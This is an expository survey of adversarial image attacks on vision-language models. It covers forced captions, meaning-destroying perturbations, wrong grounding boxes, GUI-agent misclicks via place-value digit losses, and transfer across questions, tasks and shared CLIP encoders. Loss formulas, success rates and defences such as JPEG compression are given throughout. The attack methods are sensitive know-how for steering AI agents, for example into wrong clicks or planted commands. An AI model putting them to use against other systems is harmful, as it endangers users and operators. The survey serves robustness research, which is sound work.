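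Show-and-Fool produced the exact target caption for 95.8% of 1,000 COCO images, and for 95.4% when it used the ordinary log-probability loss. Most of the failed captions still shared many words with the target. The attack penalizes the total size of the perturbation instead of capping the change to each pixel, so it has no ε to compare with other papers. The targets were also fairly easy, since each was a caption that the same model had written for another photograph. The result is therefore weak evidence about strings that a captioning model would never write, such as a web address.

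A second version of the attack requires only that certain keywords appear somewhere in the caption. For each keyword, the loss uses the position where the word is closest to having the top score. Two keywords may compete for the same position, as "dog" and "cat" do after "A". Once one keyword leads at a position, the loss therefore blocks the others there. Because the attacker no longer has a complete target sentence to feed in, the model captions the current image every five steps, and that caption becomes the input for the next steps. This brings the optimization closer to what the model will write. The attack succeeded 97.1% of the time with one keyword, 97.5% with two and 96.0% with three. With the keywords "dog", "cat" and "frisbee", the model captioned an altered photograph of a cake "A dog and a cat are playing with a frisbee".

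The same paper contains the most direct test of whether a classifier attack works on captions. Chen and colleagues ran two standard attacks on Inception-v3 as a classifier, using 800 labeled photographs from ImageNet. Both attacks produced the chosen wrong label every time. When Show-and-Tell captioned the altered images, a word for that label appeared in only 34.5% of the captions for one attack and 22.4% for the other, even though a much broader word, such as "food" for "broccoli", counted as a match. The classifier attacks' perturbations were also larger on average than those of Show-and-Fool.

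The form of the output may not explain the whole difference. Chen and colleagues mention, when comparing two captioning models, that caption training fine-tunes the convolutional network. If the classifier they attacked still had its original weights, some attacks failed because they did not transfer between two slightly different networks.

They also tested transfer directly by giving adversarial images made for Show-and-Tell to a second captioning model, Show-Attend-and-Tell. They measured word overlap with BLEU-1, roughly the share of a caption's words that also occur in a reference caption. At the strongest setting, the second model's captions scored 0.534 against the attacker's target and 0.339 against its own original captions. The two models' captions for clean photographs scored only 0.649 against each other, so 0.534 is close to the highest score one could expect. In one case, the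 target was "A man riding a wave on top of a surfboard" and the second model wrote "A man on a surfboard in the air". This transfer needed perturbations about ten times as large as those in the main experiment, and both models used the Inception-v3 design and were trained on COCO.

Show-and-Fool claimed to be the first attack on image captioning, but *Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism* (2017) appeared earlier that year. It attacked a model that finds regions in an image and describes each one. In one example, the model still drew its boxes around the plates but described every plate as "a window on a building". This is one of the few early cases where an attacked model still located objects correctly but captioned them wrongly.

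Some attacks still use the log-probability loss. *CaptionFool* (2026) adapts Patch-Fool, an attack on classifiers, to the captioning model BLIP, mainly by replacing the loss on a label with the loss on a sentence of the form "a picture of a [target term]".

### An untargeted attack on meaning

*On Evaluating the Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) argues that conventional untargeted attacks are often ineffective because one photograph has so many correct descriptions. Its black-box attack, MABA, doesn't use token probabilities. The attacker uses only CLIP, whose image encoder $f$ and text encoder $g$ produce vectors that can be compared, and alters the image to make its vector as different as possible from that of the reference caption $y$. Paraphrases have similar vectors, so moving the image away from one correct caption should also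 move it away from the others.

MABA adds two parts to this objective. The first is a matrix $A$ that projects both vectors into a smaller space, where an image and its caption share as much information as possible. It stands in for the unknown projection layer of the model under attack. The second is a penalty on the features that distinguish one patch of the image from another. At six layers of the encoder, the attack subtracts the average patch vector from every patch token, then measures how much the remainders vary in each direction. These amounts are the singular values $\sigma_i$, and the attack shrinks the ten largest. Written as a minimization, the whole objective is

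$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\cos\big(A^\top f(x+\delta),\,A^\top g(y)\big)+\frac{\lambda}{6}\sum_{l=12}^{17}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\big(\sigma_i^{(l)}\big)^{2.5}$$

with λ = 0.36. The reason for the penalty is that earlier attacks also shrank the largest singular values in every encoder tested, and the stronger attacks shrank them more.

Li and colleagues altered 1,000 COCO photographs with a perturbation limit of ε = 16/255, then used them for captioning and for 5,162 questions from VQAv2. GPT-4o scored how well each caption agreed with the human captions, and those scores are shown here from 0 to 100. Answers were scored with the standard VQA accuracy metric.

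| Model | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Answers, clean | Answers, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 82.0 | 43.0 | 81.5 | 60.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.5 | 26.9 | 81.0 | 52.4 |
| InternVL3-8B | 79.8 | 27.2 | 79.5 | 54.2 |
| GPT-5 | 84.5 | 42.1 | 80.9 | 62.2 |
| Claude 4.5 | 81.3 | 44.0 | 72.4 | 61.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.0 | 39.1 | 79.7 | 57.9 |

These are large effects for an attacker who never queried any of the models. The paper reports average relative falls of 58.4% in its semantic measures for captions and 31.6% in accuracy for answers, though the two figures are on different scales.

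The paper cites earlier work for its argument about conventional untargeted attacks and doesn't test it in its experiments. The three attacks in its main comparison all steer the image towards a chosen target. With MABA, 55.3% of captions scored below 50, compared with 36.9% for the strongest of the three. This is good evidence that an attacker without access to the model does more damage by steering the image away from the truth than towards a target. None of the three attacks lowers a caption's likelihood, so the comparison provides no evidence about that method. Li and colleagues trained the matrix $A$ on the part of COCO that supplied the test photographs, so MABA may do somewhat worse on new ones.

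An attack can make captions less accurate while bringing their wording closer to the reference captions. On the model MiniCPM-o, the older AttackVLM method raised CIDEr, the usual caption score, from 47.6 to 57.8, while GPT-4o's score for the captions fell from 79.6 to 61.3.

Accuracy also fell by different amounts for different answer types, from 82.7% to 68.7% on yes/no questions, from 58.3% to 35.1% on counting questions, and from 67.1% to 37.6% on the remaining questions. Li and colleagues call yes/no the most robust type and suggest that fully reversing the meaning of a prominent object is difficult. Guessing may explain much of this robustness. If a blind guess is right half the time, seeing the image added only 32.7 points on yes/no questions, and the model lost 14.0 of them, or 43%. On the remaining questions, it lost 44% even if blind guessing scored zero. This estimate is rough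 because the real blind scores are probably higher for both types, but it removes most of the apparent advantage of yes/no questions.

### Can the attacker treat every task as one string?

Free text also gives the attacker more outputs to aim at, such as "eject" in the stop-or-go test. NVIDIA advises developers to plan for unexpected output. A program that accepts only the two expected words would reject "eject" but not a false "go".

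*Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* (2025) extends this idea to whole replies with a method called VMA. For any task, the attacker chooses a string and optimizes the image until the model writes it. The string can be a false answer, a false caption, or the coordinates of a wrong box, although a loss on digits does not reflect that 499 is close to 500. This removes the paraphrase problem, because the attacker aims at one wrong output instead of trying to avoid all the right ones.

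Ordinary projected gradient descent failed to give precise control over LLaVA's output on random pairs of prompts and images. VMA instead computes the image from an unconstrained variable in a way that always keeps the perturbation within budget, so it needs no clipping. Show-and-Fool had used a similar trick to keep pixel values in their valid range. With white-box access, VMA succeeds about 90% of the time, which supports the claim that one method can cover many tasks.

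That figure comes from GPT-4o's judgement rather than an exact match, and how much this matters depends on the target caption. The targets in *Robust CLIP* include "Sell your stocks. Financial markets are crashing" and a command that sends an email to a given address. The first would still serve the attacker with a few words changed, but a single wrong character could make the command fail.

The claim is much weaker without white-box access. An attacker who can't compute gradients through the model can often make it wrong, but has far less control over what it writes. The VMA paper itself reports poor transfer between architectures. Other black-box results are consistent with this: in the *SGHA-Attack* experiments, an older attack on LLaVA-NeXT made most replies wrong but few of them match the target, and MABA did more damage than three targeted methods because it had no target.

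The other weak point is long outputs, which the VMA paper finds harder to produce. If each target token independently had a 98% chance of getting the top score, a ten-token target would succeed 82% of the time and a hundred-token target 13%. In practice, each token depends on the ones before it. After "A man riding a wave on top of a", the model is already likely to write "surfboard", so an ordinary sentence becomes easier to produce as it goes on. A random web address isn't predictable in this way, so the perturbation has to force nearly every character.

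## How are boxes and click coordinates attacked?

To force a wrong box, an attacker first has to know how the model produces its boxes. Some systems pick a box from a list, so the attacker has to make a wrong entry score highest. Current vision-language models usually write the coordinates as digits, so the attacker has to change those digits enough to move the box off the object. Slightly different digits can be just as correct, as a paraphrased caption can. A model that clicks a wide button at 513 instead of 512 still clicks the right button, so an attack that only makes "512" less likely may achieve nothing.

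### Systems that pick from a list

In older grounding systems, a detector proposes boxes around everything that looks like an object, and a vision-language model scores each box against the phrase. An attacker can raise the score of a wrong box or, if the detector also receives the altered image, degrade the proposed boxes, but can't make the system return an arbitrary box.

ReCLIP is a system of this kind that uses CLIP for the scoring, so an attack on the encoder alone can affect it directly. *VEAttack* (2025) reports that 100 steps at ε = 2/255 cut ReCLIP's accuracy on the RefCOCO validation set from 48.2% to 27.1%. A variant of the older AttackVLM method lowered it to 28.9%, although the paper calls its own result significantly better than earlier attacks. Both attacks lowered accuracy by at least 19 points, so VEAttack's refinements seem to matter less than disturbing the encoder's vectors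 at all.

ALBEF also picks from a list of proposals, but it has no output for locations. Instead, it uses its matching head, a small classifier that predicts whether a phrase fits an image. The model combines the image and the phrase into one vector $m$, and the head compares $m$ with two stored vectors, $w_0$ for "no match" and $w_1$ for "match". To find the red cup, ALBEF computes the match score $m\cdot w_1$ and traces it back to the parts of the image that raised it. This produces a heatmap, which ALBEF uses to rank the proposals.

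The attack in *A Unified Understanding of Adversarial Vulnerability* goes after the match score. The attacker maximizes an ordinary two-class loss,

$$L=-\ln\frac{e^{m\cdot w_1}}{e^{m\cdot w_0}+e^{m\cdot w_1}}$$

so that the model judges the phrase not to fit the picture. At ε = 2/255, ten steps lowered accuracy on the RefCOCO+ validation set from 58.4% to 36.5%, and a single step lowered it to 41.7%. An attack that only pushed the model's embedding away from its original value did less damage, leaving accuracy at 45.8%.

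Even this loss is only loosely related to the box the model chooses. If a perturbation lowered the whole heatmap evenly, the match score would collapse but the same proposal would still rank first. The attack produces a wrong box only when it also makes a wrong proposal score higher than the right one on the heatmap, which may be why accuracy didn't fall further. The same method cut accuracy from 79.9% to 5.7% on visual entailment, where the model judges whether a sentence follows from a picture and the classifier's label is itself the answer. For grounding, a loss that compared heatmap values inside the right proposal with those inside a wrong one would fit better, but it would take more compute because computing the heatmap already requires a gradient.

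The fixed list of proposals also gives some protection, because drawing the model's heatmap onto a patch can't produce a wrong box unless a proposal covers that spot. In the paper's illustrations, a patch made to match a chosen text does draw ALBEF's heatmap onto itself. But a visible, randomly placed patch covering 2% of the image lowered accuracy only from 58.4% to 55.9%.

### Changing the phrase

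Grounding models take a phrase as well as an image, and an attacker can alter either. In the ALBEF experiments, changing one token of the phrase without changing the image lowered accuracy from 58.4% to 49.2%. Attacking both lowered it to 34.1%, only about two points below the accuracy under the image attack alone.

Chang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Testing for Visual Grounding via Image-Aware Property Reduction*, use both the image and the phrase but alter only the phrase. Their method, PEELING, removes details that the model shouldn't need. If a photograph shows one white bird behind two brown ones, "a white bird" identifies it as well as a longer description does. In a sample that Chang and colleagues inspected by hand, 46.2% of the phrases contained at least one unnecessary detail.

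PEELING has ChatGPT split a phrase into the object and its properties, then drops some or all of the properties. A question-answering model checks the shortened phrase against the image by answering how many such objects there are, whether there is more than one, and whether any is only a reflection. If all three answers fit, PEELING keeps the phrase in the test, translates it into German and back, swaps in a synonym and adds a typing error.

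The grounding model OFA-VG located 89.3% of objects correctly with the original RefCOCO phrases and 68.0% with the altered ones. Human checkers judged that about 10% of the altered phrases they sampled no longer identified the right object. Even if the model failed on every faulty phrase, its accuracy on the valid ones would be about 76%, still well below 89.3%. The comparison is also imperfect because the altered phrases come only from descriptions with more detail than needed to identify the object, while the 89.3% covers the whole test set.

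PEELING produces short, slightly clumsy descriptions of the kind a hurried user might type, without searching for phrases that fool this particular model. Because the model still fails on many of these descriptions, the result is more about ordinary reliability than about attacks.

### Boxes written as text

Gao, Bai and colleagues (2024) present *Adversarial Robustness for Visual Grounding of Multimodal Large Language Models* as the first work on attacks against grounding in such models. They attacked the 7-billion-parameter MiniGPT-v2, which writes its boxes as text, using full access to its weights and 100 steps of projected gradient descent at ε = 16/255. They tested the model on eight splits of the RefCOCO family, with the usual IoU threshold of 0.5.

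They tried two untargeted losses. The embedding attack uses only the vision encoder $f$ and pushes the image's vectors as far as possible from their original values:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2^2$$

The box-text attack uses the whole model. It lowers the log-probability of the correct box, written as text, just as the standard untargeted captioning attack lowers the log-probability of a reference caption.

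Averaged over the eight splits, accuracy was 81.2% without an attack, 23.2% under the embedding attack and 38.9% under the box-text attack. (The paper's text gives 33.9% for the last figure, but the eight results in its table average 38.9%, so 33.9% is probably a typo.) Surprisingly, the embedding attack reduced accuracy far more even though it needs only the encoder, while the box-text attack uses the phrase, the correct box and all of the model's weights.

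Gao and colleagues suggest that the embedding attack disrupts the visual features directly, while the box-text attack mainly affects text generation and so matters less for a task that depends on the image. This explanation is hard to accept because both attacks change only pixels and affect the language model through the same encoder. A later experiment on screenshots, described below, suggests that the problem is the loss itself.

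Gao and colleagues also tried two targeted attacks. The first tried to make the model return the same box for every phrase, in the top-left corner and covering 4% of the image. MiniGPT-v2 returned that box 0.1% of the time on clean images and 61.8% under attack. The second tried to make the model return the box of the next object in the same image, so that a request for the cup returns the plate and a request for the plate returns the newspaper. This worked 30.1% of the time, but the model already returned the target box for 8.9% of clean images, so the attack accounts for about 21 percentage points.

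Some of that 8.9% will come from overlapping objects and ordinary model errors. The paper's formula may also contribute, because in an image with only one annotated object, the "next" object is that same object, so a correct answer would count as a successful attack. Tian and colleagues avoid this in their own targeted grounding test by aiming at another object's box if there is one, and at the top-left corner if there isn't.

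Gao and colleagues think that swapping boxes is harder than sending every phrase to one corner box because the corner box is larger and always in the same place. Swapping may also be harder because the model must still use the phrase to produce a specific wrong answer, whereas the corner attack can work by making the model ignore the phrase. How much this matters depends on whether one altered image had to work for all the phrases at once. This is unclear because the formulas are written for one phrase at a time.

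### Clicks on a screen

A wrong click can submit a form or open a malicious link, whereas a wrong box in a photograph is usually harmless. In *On the Robustness of GUI Grounding Models Against Image Attacks*, Zhao, Chen and Wang (2025) used the same kinds of loss to attack models that find buttons and fields in screenshots. They tested the models on ScreenSpot-v2, again with 100 steps at ε = 16/255. The next study also uses two of these models: OS-Atlas-Base-7B, which outputs a box and clicks its centre, and UGround-V1-7B, which outputs a single point.

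Their untargeted attack, the embedding attack, caused a relative fall in accuracy of 59.0% for OS-Atlas and 41.3% for UGround. That works out to a drop from 82% to about 35% for OS-Atlas and from 87% to about 52% for UGround.

For both models, on mobile, desktop and web screens, accuracy fell proportionally more when the target was an icon than when it was text. On mobile screens, for instance, UGround lost 22.6% of its accuracy on text and 44.1% on icons. A text button often contains words from the instruction, which the model can match exactly, while an icon has to be interpreted. The models were also less accurate on icons before the attack, so their correct answers probably had less margin for error.

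In their targeted attack, Zhao and colleagues maximized the probability that the model would output the coordinates of a location in the top-left corner. The target region covered 0.04% of the image, a hundredth of the area used in the MiniGPT-v2 experiment. On a 0–1000 scale, a square of that size is 20 units wide. The predicted location fell inside the target 0.4% of the time with OS-Atlas and 9.9% with UGround.

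Shrinking the screenshots to about 200,000 pixels raised the targeted rates sharply, to 3.7% for OS-Atlas and 23.3% for UGround. The researchers tested a third model, SeeClick, only at this size, and it clicked the target region 76.3% of the time. SeeClick builds on Qwen-VL, an older base model than the Qwen2-VL behind the other two. These numbers are weak evidence that newer models at full resolution resist targeted attacks, because the attacker used a poor loss.

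### Place value

Suppose the correct click is at 512 on the horizontal axis, and the button runs from 480 to 544. An attack that changes one digit can have very different effects:

| Digit changed | New coordinate | Results outside the button |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 12 to 912 | 9 of 9 |
| Tens | 502 to 592 | 5 of 9 |
| Ones | 510 to 519 | 0 of 9 |

On a screen 1,920 pixels wide, changing the hundreds digit by one moves the click 100 units (192 pixels), while changing the ones digit by one moves it 1 unit (about 2 pixels). The ordinary token loss does not account for this difference. Lowering the probability of the final "2" from 90% to 10% raises the loss exactly as much as doing the same to the hundreds digit "5", although only the change to the "5" moves the click off the button.

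Ran and Zhao (2026), in *MissClick*, build place value into the loss. For an untargeted attack, they replace each digit by its average under the model's probabilities, computed over the ten digit tokens with teacher forcing. If $p_j(v)$ is the probability of digit $v$ at position $j$ and $a_j$ is that position's place value (100, 10 or 1), the soft coordinate is

$$\tilde c=\sum_j a_j\sum_{v=0}^{9}v\,p_j(v)$$

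The attack then maximizes the squared distance between the soft click $\tilde u$, made from these coordinates, and the centre $u$ of the correct element:

$$L_U=\|\tilde u-u\|_2^2$$

For a model that writes a box, $\tilde u$ is the centre of the soft box. Suppose the model gives "5" a probability of 60% and "9" a probability of 40% for the first digit of 512, and is certain of the other two. The average first digit is 6.6 and the soft coordinate is 672, so the loss reflects a shift of 160 units, even though the model would still write 512 because "5" is the most likely digit. The average can approach 9 only if nearly all the probability moves to "9", so pushing the soft click further away eventually changes the click the model outputs.

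The same trick fails for a targeted attack, because an average in the middle of the range can come from digits at both ends. In Ran and Zhao's example, the attacker wants a 5 in the hundreds place, and the model assigns 48% to "1", 16% to "8" and 36% to "9". The average is exactly 5, so the optimizer measures no error for that digit. But the model outputs "1", the most likely digit, and the click lands about 400 units from the target.

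The same thing happened in their tests on OS-Atlas, where most attacks that minimized the distance from the soft click to the target failed. In the median failure, the soft click was 0.028 from the centre of the target but the actual click was 0.396 away, with the screen's width and height each scaled to 1.

For targeted attacks, they therefore raise the probability of each target digit $d^*_j$ directly, and weight it by place value:

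$$L_T=-\frac{\sum_j a_j\ln p_j(d^*_j)}{\sum_j a_j}$$

where the sums run over the digits of all the coordinates. Within a three-digit number, the hundreds digit gets 100/111 of the weight, or 90%. The attack pays for this with less control over the ones digit, but that rarely matters. The median target covered 0.8% of the screen, which as a square would be about 89 units wide.

### Which loss works best?

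Ran and Zhao tested the losses on OS-Atlas and UGround using ScreenSpot-v2. They ran the attacks with 100 steps and ε = 16/255, the same budget as the 2025 study, and counted only tasks the model had solved on the clean screenshot. For targeted attacks, they randomly chose a target element on the same screen that did not overlap the correct one. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Loss | Untargeted, OS-Atlas | Untargeted, UGround | Targeted, OS-Atlas | Targeted, UGround |
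|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance | 58.5 | 42.2 | – | – |
| All tokens | 37.9 | 27.1 | 13.1 | 15.6 |
| Digits, equal weight | 43.9 | 27.0 | 35.2 | 50.7 |
| Digits, weighted by place | 62.7 | 53.9 | 44.9 | 62.7 |
| Soft-coordinate distance | 75.1 | 72.9 | 15.7 | 27.6 |

A loss on soft coordinates clearly works best for untargeted attacks but does poorly for targeted ones, as the averaging example would suggest. Weighting digits by place value helps with both. On UGround, limiting the untargeted loss to digits did not improve the success rate, but then weighting those digits by place value doubled it.

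Every output under the two best attacks contained readable coordinates, so the rates count clicks in the wrong places rather than broken replies. The embedding results are also close to the 59.0% and 41.3% that Zhao and colleagues found, which is reassuring given that the two papers calculate success slightly differently.

The table suggests a better explanation for the odd result on MiniGPT-v2. The box-text attack was probably weak because much of its optimization went into digits that barely move the box, not because it worked through text generation. The soft-coordinate attack also works through text generation, yet it beats the embedding attack by 17 points on OS-Atlas and 31 on UGround. Nobody seems to have tried soft coordinates on MiniGPT-v2, so this explanation remains a guess for that model.

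On MiniGPT-v2 and both screen models, the ordinary token loss did less untargeted damage than an attack that never used the language model. On UGround, the token loss broke 27% of the correct clicks, while the soft-coordinate loss broke 73% with the same budget and number of steps. Testing with the token loss alone can therefore overstate a grounding model's robustness.

Switching to the embedding attack doesn't fully solve the problem either, because it was weaker than the soft-coordinate loss here, and its counterpart on ALBEF was weaker than the attack on the matching head. A more careful test would run several losses on each image and count the model as fooled if any of them succeeds.

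The 2025 study's targeted success rate of 0.4% on OS-Atlas probably reflects the tiny target and the weak loss as much as the model itself. With the same token loss, Ran and Zhao hit their larger targets 13.1% of the time on OS-Atlas, and the place-weighted loss raised this to 44.9%. Success also depended on the target's distance from the right element. For the farthest quarter of targets, the place-weighted attack succeeded 32.0% of the time on OS-Atlas and 52.0% on UGround.

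### Why boxes are harder to steer than points

The place-weighted attack still failed on more than half of the targets on OS-Atlas, and teacher forcing appears to be a large part of the reason. When the model was given the target's earlier digits, the target digit had the top score at 96.1% of the hundreds positions, but when the model generated freely, it produced the target hundreds digit only 58.0% of the time. The drop was smaller for UGround, from 90.0% to 76.6%.

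This measures the gap more clearly than the experiment with "A coconut." and suggests a mechanism. The place-weighted loss gives the ones digit very little weight, so the first number the model writes will often differ from the target in its last digit. The model then continues from text that the attacker never used during optimization. After the first number, UGround has one more to write and OS-Atlas has three, which would fit the larger loss on OS-Atlas. Zhao and colleagues had also suspected that boxes are harder to target than points.

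If this is right, the attacker might close some of the gap by updating the reference text with the model's output during the optimization, as Show-and-Fool did for keywords.

### How far the click attacks reach

Both losses assume the model writes one token per decimal digit, which some models don't do. Gao and colleagues mention KOSMOS-2, which adds special location tokens to its vocabulary, and Ran and Zhao mention GUI-Actor, which selects a place on the screen without writing coordinates. An attacker could probably adapt the soft-coordinate idea to location tokens by averaging over positions instead of digits, but the published results don't cover such models.

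The soft-coordinate attack can succeed with less than the full perturbation budget. At ε = 4/255, it still succeeded about 54% of the time on both models in a subset of 300 tasks. On UGround, it needed only ten steps to match what the embedding attack achieved in 100.

Attacks work much less often on models other than the one they were designed for. Screenshots that Ran and Zhao altered for OS-Atlas misled UGround 17.0% of the time, and those altered for UGround misled OS-Atlas 38.6% of the time. For targeted attacks, the rates were 3.4% and 8.7%, respectively. Both models build on Qwen2-VL, so transfer to an unrelated model would probably be lower.

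The embedding attack is weaker in the white-box setting, but it has an advantage when images made on one model are used against another. Images made with it on UGround misled OS-Atlas 54.7% of the time, nearly as often as images made on OS-Atlas itself (58.5%). Images made on OS-Atlas misled UGround only 14.2% of the time. An attacker without the target's weights might therefore prefer the embedding attack, at least for some pairs of models.

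Simple image processing also stopped most of the attacks. JPEG compression at quality 75 cut the untargeted success rate from 75.1% to 19.6% on OS-Atlas and from 72.9% to 16.8% on UGround. A light Gaussian blur cut the rates to 20.9% and 13.1%. Targeted success fell below 5% in every case. Compression alone lowered OS-Atlas's accuracy on clean screenshots from 84.2% to 79.3%, so about 6 of the remaining 19.6 points could come from the compression rather than the attack.

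These figures come from attacks that didn't account for the compression or the blur. Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, so an attacker can compute gradients through it and look for a perturbation that still works after blurring. NVIDIA did something similar when it trained its patch under shifts and rotations. Ran and Zhao didn't test such an attack, and they say their results don't establish robustness against one.

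An attacker who lacks the model's weights, or expects the image to be compressed, can also make visible changes. *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* (2026) adds decoy icons to screenshots, and its examples include Claude Sonnet 4.6 clicking outside the target element.

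## Does an image that fools one question or task fool the others?

An attacker who alters a photograph may not know what the user will ask about it. The user might ask whether there is a cup, then how many plates there are, then ask for a description, and the same altered image has to fool the model each time. An attack can transfer to another question, task or model. Many experiments change two of these at once, which makes it hard to tell why an attack succeeded or failed.

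### From one question to another

An attack that changes the answer to "Is there a cup on the table?" from "yes" to "no" only has to disrupt whatever the model uses to recognize the cup. The gradient comes from that one answer, so the optimization does not favor changes that also disrupt recognition of other objects, such as a newspaper in the same image.

Another reason an attack on one question may not change other answers is that some models use the question when extracting information from the image. In InstructBLIP, a small network called the Q-Former sits between the vision encoder and the language model. It takes 257 image vectors and the question and returns 32 vectors, so a new question extracts different information from the same altered image. In LLaVA, the encoder and projection layer don't use the question, so the language model receives the same altered vectors whatever the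 user asks.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *QAVA*, measured how much an attack on one question affects the answers to others. They used 32 photographs from VQAv2 with 50 questions each, and 20 steps of projected gradient descent at ε = 8/255. When they attacked one question per photograph, InstructBLIP's average score over all 50 fell from 78.0 to 57.1. The attacked question can account for at most 2 of those 21 points, so nearly all of the drop came from questions that were not attacked. Attacking all 50 questions lowered the score to 42.4. Attacking one question therefore left many other answers intact, but it lowered the score more than half as much as attacking all 50.

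QAVA itself is an attack for when the question is unknown. It samples random questions from the dataset, which may have nothing to do with the photograph ("What type of pizza is that?"), and pushes the Q-Former's output $Q$ away from its original value for each question $q_k$:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big\|Q(f(x+\delta),q_k)-Q(f(x),q_k)\big\|_2^2$$

Here $f$ is the vision encoder. The table compares this loss with the usual one, which lowers the probability of the model's original answers.

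| Loss | Questions used in the attack | Score on all 50 questions |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 78.0 |
| Answer tokens | 1 about the photograph | 57.1 |
| Answer tokens | all 50 | 42.4 |
| Answer tokens | 1 random | 62.8 |
| Answer tokens | 25 random | 54.5 |
| Q-Former output | 1 random | 45.7 |
| Q-Former output | 10 random | 44.9 |
| Q-Former output | 25 random | 44.1 |

QAVA, using ten random questions, does almost as much damage as the attack that was given every question in advance. It is about 20 times faster and uses a fifth of the memory because it never runs the language model.

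The number of questions matters little. With the answer-token loss, using 25 random questions instead of one lowers the score by 8 points. With the Q-Former loss, the difference is under 2 points, and repeated runs vary by about one point. Zhang and colleagues say that more questions strengthen the attack, but most of QAVA's advantage comes from where it applies the loss. They have no explanation for why irrelevant questions work. The altered image vectors may change the Q-Former's output in much the same way whatever the question.

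Yes/no answers held up best under QAVA, falling from 94.3 to 73.8, while answers that were neither yes/no nor numbers fell from 67.0 to 22.1. If blind guessing scores 50 on yes/no questions and zero on the others, the attack removed 46% of what seeing the image added to the first score and 67% of what it added to the second. This gap is wider than in the MABA experiment, where the same correction left the two types almost equal. The estimate is rough, because the gap would disappear if blind guessing scored 64 on yes/no questions.

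*An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies* (Luo, Gu and colleagues, 2024) introduced CroPA, which handles unknown prompts differently. The attacker chooses a target reply, then alternates between changing the image to make that reply more likely and changing the prompt's vectors to make it less likely. Optimizing the image against prompts that resist it should help it work with ordinary ones. Afterward, the attacker discards the altered prompts and keeps only the image.

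According to Zhang and colleagues, CroPA is designed to make a model answer every question with a reply such as "none" or "don't know", while QAVA is designed to produce wrong answers. A fixed reply is like the corner box in the MiniGPT-v2 experiments, because both attacks can succeed by making the model ignore what the user asked. A fixed reply is also easier to notice than a plausible wrong answer.

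### From questions to captions

QAVA's images also make captions worse, although the attack uses only questions. On 500 photographs, they lowered InstructBLIP's CIDEr score from 160.5 to 16.9. Images made with the answer-token loss and the same number of random questions lowered it only to 71.4. QAVA's loss, which transferred better between questions, thus also transferred better to captioning.

The same study tested InstructBLIP's adversarial images on the captions of two other models, which changes the task and the model at once.

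| Captioning model | Vision encoder | CIDEr, clean | CIDEr, attacked | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | EVA-CLIP | 160.5 | 16.9 | 89% |
| MiniGPT-4 | EVA-CLIP | 89.7 | 12.9 | 86% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | OpenAI's CLIP | 116.9 | 82.3 | 30% |

MiniGPT-4 uses the same kind of encoder as InstructBLIP and also has a Q-Former, and the attack worked almost as well on it as on the original model. LLaVA has a different encoder and no Q-Former, and the attack lost about two-thirds of its effect. In this experiment, changing the task affected the attack much less than changing the parts that process the image. VEAttack, the encoder-only attack that also lowered ReCLIP's accuracy, has also been tested for transfer between captioning and question answering.

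### Images made for classifiers

An early report found almost no transfer between tasks. Gurbaxani and Mishra (2018), in *Traits & Transferability of Adversarial Examples against Instance Segmentation & Object Detection*, made images that fooled ImageNet classifiers, then tested them on two object detectors, a segmentation model and a captioning model. The detectors' boxes and the segmentation model's outlines did not visibly change, and the paper reports that the captions were identical.

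The evidence is a handful of example images, and the captions do differ. In the snowboarder image, the new caption is a harmless paraphrase. In the baseball image, "throwing a baseball on a field" became "swinging a bat at a ball", which describes a different action. A strict judge could count that as a successful attack.

These results are better evidence about the attacks than about the tasks. In one example, ResNet-50 labeled an altered image of a dog "tennis ball", but VGG16, another classifier, still labeled it "golden retriever", so the attack failed on a new model even though the task was the same. Cropping the image from 224 by 224 pixels to 223 by 222 also changed the label from "tennis ball" back to a breed of retriever. Gurbaxani and Mishra attribute the attack's failure on detectors to cropping, because detectors classify regions cut out of the image. Cropping can't explain the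 captioning results, since a captioning model of this kind reads the whole image.

The Show-and-Fool paper found that images made to fool a classifier partly transferred to a captioning model, but the classifier and the captioning model's encoder shared a network design, which probably helped.

### Attacking the encoder that many models share

Many current systems build on CLIP, so an attacker can skip the individual tasks and attack CLIP's features. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *As Firm As Their Foundations*, tested this on more than 20 models for segmentation, object detection, captioning and question answering. Their attack, Patch Representation Misalignment (PRM), needs only a public CLIP encoder. It turns the vector of every patch away from its original direction, at every layer:

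$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\sum_{l}\sum_{p}\cos\big(f_l^p(x+\delta),\,f_l^p(x)\big)$$

Here $f_l^p$ is the vector for patch $p$ at layer $l$, and the sum also includes the class token. The researchers used 250 steps at ε = 8/255.

The table compares PRM with two other losses. The first is the training loss of SAN, a segmentation model that labels every pixel. For this loss, the attacker has full access to SAN. The second, NRD, measures the overall distance between the encoder's original and altered features. SAN's score is the IoU between predicted and correct regions, averaged over categories. The question-answering test is OK-VQA, whose questions require knowledge beyond the image.

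| Attack | SAN, segmentation | LLaVA, captions (CIDEr) | LLaVA, answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 106.9 | 54.1 |
| SAN's training loss | 7.1 | 100.7 | 52.3 |
| NRD | 34.3 | 101.1 | 52.6 |
| PRM | 6.1 | 57.0 | 37.6 |

An image can fool both segmentation and captioning if the loss used to make it doesn't depend on either task. Images made with SAN's own loss ruin its segmentation but barely affect LLaVA's captions. PRM, which doesn't use SAN, damages segmentation just as badly and also cuts LLaVA's caption score by almost half.

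Every move from SAN to LLaVA in this table changes both the model and the task. LLaVA's encoder is also larger than the one PRM attacked, so PRM had to work despite both changes.

The type of encoder matters too. When Hu and colleagues repeated the attack using a convolutional version of CLIP, LLaVA's CIDEr fell only to 84.7. The score of CapDec, a captioning model with a convolutional encoder, fell from 92.4 to 29.7, compared with 40.6 when the attack used a transformer. This pattern didn't hold for two transformer-based segmentation models, which the convolutional version damaged more.

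PRM attacks each patch separately because the part of the image a task will need can't be known in advance. A question about a cup needs a few patches, whereas segmentation needs nearly all of them. The attack was weaker when the researchers compared all the patches as one long vector. With that comparison, an attack can reach a low similarity by changing some patches greatly and others hardly at all.

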